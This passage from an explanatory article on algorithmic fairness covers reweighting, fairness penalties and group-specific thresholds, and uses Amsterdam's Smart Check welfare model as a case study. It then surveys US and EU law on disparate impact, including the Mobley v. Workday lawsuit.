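After weighting, each cell counts as 250 people, so group membership no longer predicts the label, and neither does a surname that predicted it only because it indicated the group. The developer then fits the model as usual, but multiplies each person's error by their weight.

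If investigators had been harsher on group A, the weights partly correct for this. If group A really did submit more faulty claims, the new model will underestimate that group's risk and overestimate group B's. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence about whether the labels are accurate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites work on hiring by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled data to equalise base rates. The results looked equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study.

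Developers who intervene in the objective train the model to minimise

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ (lambda) sets how much a point of inequality counts against a point of error. Suppose one version of a model has a 20% error rate and a 10-point gap, and another has a 21% error rate and a 4-point gap. With λ = 0.1 the first version wins, by 21.0 to 21.4. With λ = 0.5 the second wins, by 23 to 25. A variant called adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess people's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model whenever the guess is right.

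Group-specific thresholds do not change the model. The developer scores a set of past cases, calculates what share of each group every possible threshold would flag, and picks the pair of thresholds that meets the chosen criterion with the fewest errors. If an employer wants to interview the top 20% of each group, the threshold might be 0.70 for group A and 0.62 for group B. An applicant who scores 0.65 would get an interview only if they belong to group B.

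Sometimes no pair of thresholds meets the criterion exactly, so the software chooses at random among people with borderline scores. Narla noticed this when a widely used tool gave different results in otherwise identical runs. Someone near the threshold could be accepted on one run and refused on the next.

| Intervention | Does the developer need ethnicity data? | Does the decision-maker need each person's ethnicity? | Can a customer do it to a bought model? |
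|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | No | No |
| Changed objective | Yes | No | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unlike other changes to the data, the correction that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull made to their bail model would require the court to adjust the inputs of each new Black defendant.

### When separate thresholds help

Narla applied the threshold tool to 21 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets covered courts, incomes, law schools, loans, healthcare and schools, and in most of them the groups were racial. When Narla set the tool to demographic parity, it narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was more than 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was less than 5 points.

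Most of the five failures among the large gaps came from how the gaps were measured. Narla defined the gap as the difference between the most and least flagged groups, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Changing the decision about that one person moves the group's rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the tool narrowed 13 of the 14 gaps. The remaining failure disappeared when Narla set the thresholds on records that the model had not been trained on.

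The evidence that thresholds harm nearly equal models is weaker. All four of those cases came from loan data grouped by borrowers' income or type of business, so none involved ethnicity, and the largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Narla's recommendation to measure a gap carefully before trying to close it is still sensible.

Closing a gap can also make everyone worse off. One model predicted that borrowers in the lowest income quarter would default 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The tool brought the ratio close to 1, which would satisfy an auditor who checked only the ratio. But it did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from less than 4% overall, when only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of this rise came from the tool's different measure of accuracy rather than the fairness constraint.

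### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Benchmarks like these use old data and affect nobody. Amsterdam tried to correct a model that it then used on real people, and it let outside journalists examine the results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers the figures, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the people involved.

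When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. The investigator may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, which can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped Smart Check would lead to fewer investigations, find more of the faulty applications and be less biased than its staff. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

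Smart Check used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses an applicant had on file. Its developers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that makes it relatively easy to see how each input affects the score. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an employee checked each flag before a full investigation, and a different employee made the final decision on benefits.

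The training data consisted of about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the people on benefits. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. Both the label and the caseworkers' selection of the sample could carry past prejudice into the model.

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. If 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people applied, the same number from each group should face a needless investigation. The city reasoned that this spread the burden evenly, and that comparing how often flags were right mainly measured efficiency.

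### The first model's errors

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model. The last two rows follow from the others:

| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong among the flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| *Base rate* | *47%* | *60%* |
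| *True positive rate* | *44%* | *59%* |

Dividing the share of a whole group that is wrongly flagged by the group's false positive rate gives the share that did nothing wrong. That share is 53% for Dutch nationals (13.70 ÷ 25.86) and 40% for non-Dutch nationals (17.68 ÷ 43.88), so the base rates of wrongdoing are 47% and 60%.

Chouldechova's identity, which links the false positive rate to the base rate, the reliability of flags and the true positive rate, gives:

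Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.9%

Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9%

Any consistent set of counts satisfies the identity, so the match shows only that the published figures are consistent with each other. The identity is more useful for explaining why the false positive rate was 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. That ratio is the product of three factors. The difference in base rates contributed a factor of 1.67. The model also flagged a larger share of the faulty applications from non-Dutch applicants, which contributed a factor of 1.33. Its flags were more often correct for that group, which lowered the ratio by contributing a factor of 0.76.

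A critic could therefore call the model biased against non-Dutch applicants, because those who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. A defender could reply that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same disagreement, but about race instead of nationality.

Lighthouse Reports does not specify which dataset the figures come from. Base rates this high fit the training and test data, which consisted of cases somebody had already thought worth investigating. But the non-Dutch share of wrong flags is 29% higher than the Dutch share, which fits the 30% that Lighthouse Reports gives for a later trial on recent applications. In either case, the 60% base rate for non-Dutch applicants is the share whose applications an investigator judged to need a closer look. Many such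 applications contain honest mistakes, so 60% is not the share of applicants who cheat.

The city's own criterion would also have allowed some inequality between applicants who had done nothing wrong. With these base rates, wrongly flagging 13.7% of each whole group means a false positive rate of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. The non-Dutch rate is higher because a smaller share of that group had done nothing wrong. Applicants who had done nothing wrong might reasonably have preferred equal false positive rates.

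### Reweighting, and a reversal

Before using the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the people it flagged, with no consequences for those people. Non-Dutch nationals were 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

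The developers then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality who were labelled worth investigating and people with a non-Western nationality who were not, and less weight to the rest. The new model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two nationality groups. In the city's tests, it also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

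Flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, and the correction widened that gap. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. The impossibility proofs rule out equality on every measure at once, but they don't prevent several gaps from shrinking together. For example, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would bring both the false positive rates and the overall flagging rates closer. The original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people. Reweighting by nationality widened this gap, which the city had not measured.

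In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) The bias reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding faulty applications. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

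The model probably flagged too many people because most cases in its training data were investigation-worthy, whereas few ordinary applications are. This made its scores too high for the threshold of 0.56, which the city could have raised. Nobody has explained the reversal, but the weights were chosen to balance errors among people whom caseworkers had picked out in the past, and such a correction may overshoot among ordinary applicants.

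Chance may also have contributed, at least to the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in six. A pilot of this size was better suited to showing that the model flagged too many people than to measuring modest gaps between groups.

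Narla proposes that organisations keep checking a corrected model after launch, using a running total. Each month the monitor adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 11 percentage points, and it raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 15 points would trigger the alarm in the third month, but a single month at 15 points would not. Narla has tested this only on simulated changes.

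### The caseworkers

Amsterdam also measured the bias of its own staff, which organisations rarely do before replacing them. Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women. The original model more often wrongly flagged non-Dutch nationals and men, so it had not simply copied the screening process that produced its training data.

This comparison has several limits:

- The caseworkers' figures come from before the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model then replaced their screening entirely, so the city had no human decisions from the same months to compare.
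- City investigators decided whether a flag had been wrong. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of the flags on those applicants would count as mistakes, and the caseworkers would look biased against Dutch nationals even if they were not.
- The criterion covers only people who were flagged unnecessarily. It does not show which group's faulty applications caseworkers tended to overlook.
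- The figures are for nationality, so they cannot show whether caseworkers were harder on ethnic minorities with Dutch passports.

The journalists also relied on the city for their own analysis, because privacy law prevented them from seeing individual records. The city ran their tests and returned totals. It could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

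### Defenders and critics

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that ending the pilot was also a decision, because it returned applicants to a process the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it.

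The project's strongest opponents were people it would have affected. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its objections led the city to drop age and several other inputs. In March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agrees that the existing process discriminates and says the council had always held that view. She and other advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs and its own distrust of people on benefits.

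Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that even if the reweighting led to equal treatment of migrants overall, it might not do so for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. He also questioned the aim, and suggested that the city build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

Berkers and Chen are right that the city should have held its caseworkers to the same test. But their argument would be a stronger reason to continue the pilot if it had met its other goals. Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations, but it led to more of them. The council's objection is harder to settle with data, because it would apply even to a model with no gap between groups.

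### The legal problem with using ethnicity

Amsterdam needed applicants' nationality to calculate its weights, but Smart Check did not use it to score them. Group-specific thresholds, by contrast, require the decision-maker to know each person's group. They are illegal in US hiring because Title VII has, since 1991, forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race. The employer who interviewed everyone above 0.70 in group A and 0.62 in group B would break the law even if the scores understated group B's ability.

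The law is less clear on methods that use ethnicity only in development. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to New Haven's decision to discard the results of an exam that candidates had already taken. It also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Reweighting or changing the objective looks more like designing a test than altering its results. But an opponent could argue that a developer who chooses weights to change one race's results has still acted because of race. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such a case.

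Some corrections largely avoid the problem. The researchers who found the bias in the hospital cost model corrected it by changing the label, which is lawful under almost any reading of the law. A developer can also train many models of similar accuracy and use the one with the smallest gap. Developers need ethnicity data to check that the gap has shrunk, but the same formula and threshold apply to every applicant.

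### US policy since 2025

The Trump administration uses this legal difficulty as an argument against disparate-impact law itself. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to rely on disparate-impact liability as little as possible. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has since given up such cases, on the grounds that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race. The Justice Department used similar reasoning in its June 2026 opinion on Title VII.

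That opinion would also make claims much harder to win. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the opinion would treat aptitude tests and background checks as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. The workers in *Griggs*, who challenged an intelligence test, would have started at a disadvantage under this approach.

The argument that disparate-impact law forces employers to decide by race is partly right. An employer that has only one model and must reach a fixed ratio may be able to do so only by treating applicants differently by race. But the law has never required equal results. Employers can often reduce a gap by choosing a better label or dropping an irrelevant input, and the threat of liability gives them a reason to look for such changes.

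The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is withdrawing its advice on the subject. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to scrap decades-old hiring guidelines. These are apparently the 1978 guidelines that contain the 0.8 ratio.

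None of this changes Title VII. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that its disparate-impact provisions still apply to AI hiring tools. Federal agencies are unwilling to bring cases, so enforcement now depends mostly on private lawsuits and the states.

### The Workday case

The most important private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and was rejected every time. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections arrived within hours. The plaintiffs say Workday trained its AI on information about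 employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. They also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could have indicated his race.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are outside the state, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim about proxies, in which gaps in employment history indicate disability or illness. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

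In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone affected in a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and also asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday argues it makes no hiring decisions, that the three disputed features came from two companies and were trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

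Workday points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applicants are rejected or ignored with or without AI. Employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would need selection rates by race for similar jobs with the features on and off.

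The company's point about differences between employers is stronger. The pymetrics records showed that combining many employers can hide adverse impact at some of them. It could also attribute a gap at one employer to the software, even though another employer used the same software with no gap. But if each applicant has to sue alone, few will be able to afford the experts and data needed to test a model. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

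### State and European rules

States are moving in the opposite direction from Washington. California's regulators say existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring, and employers there remain responsible for decisions that software made or influenced (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026). Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use postcodes as a proxy for race when hiring with AI. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its audit law, though state auditors criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

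In Europe the main obstacle arises earlier, when a developer tries to obtain data on ethnicity. EU privacy law forbids organisations to process data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions. Nationality is not specially protected, so a city can more easily check its model by nationality than by ethnicity. Yet EU law also forbids indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact, and an organisation without ethnicity data may be unable to tell whether it is breaking that rule.

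Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, addresses this conflict by allowing providers of "high-risk" systems to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include software for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

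In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems, and to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. In the same package, it proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits.

The permission covers finding and correcting bias during development. It does not authorise an employer or a city to set a different threshold for each ethnic group. Such thresholds would still have to comply with the EU's ban on direct discrimination. Records of ethnicity are also still missing, so a Dutch city that wanted to test a welfare model by ethnicity would have to ask applicants for theirs, and many have good reason not to give it after the childcare benefits scandal.
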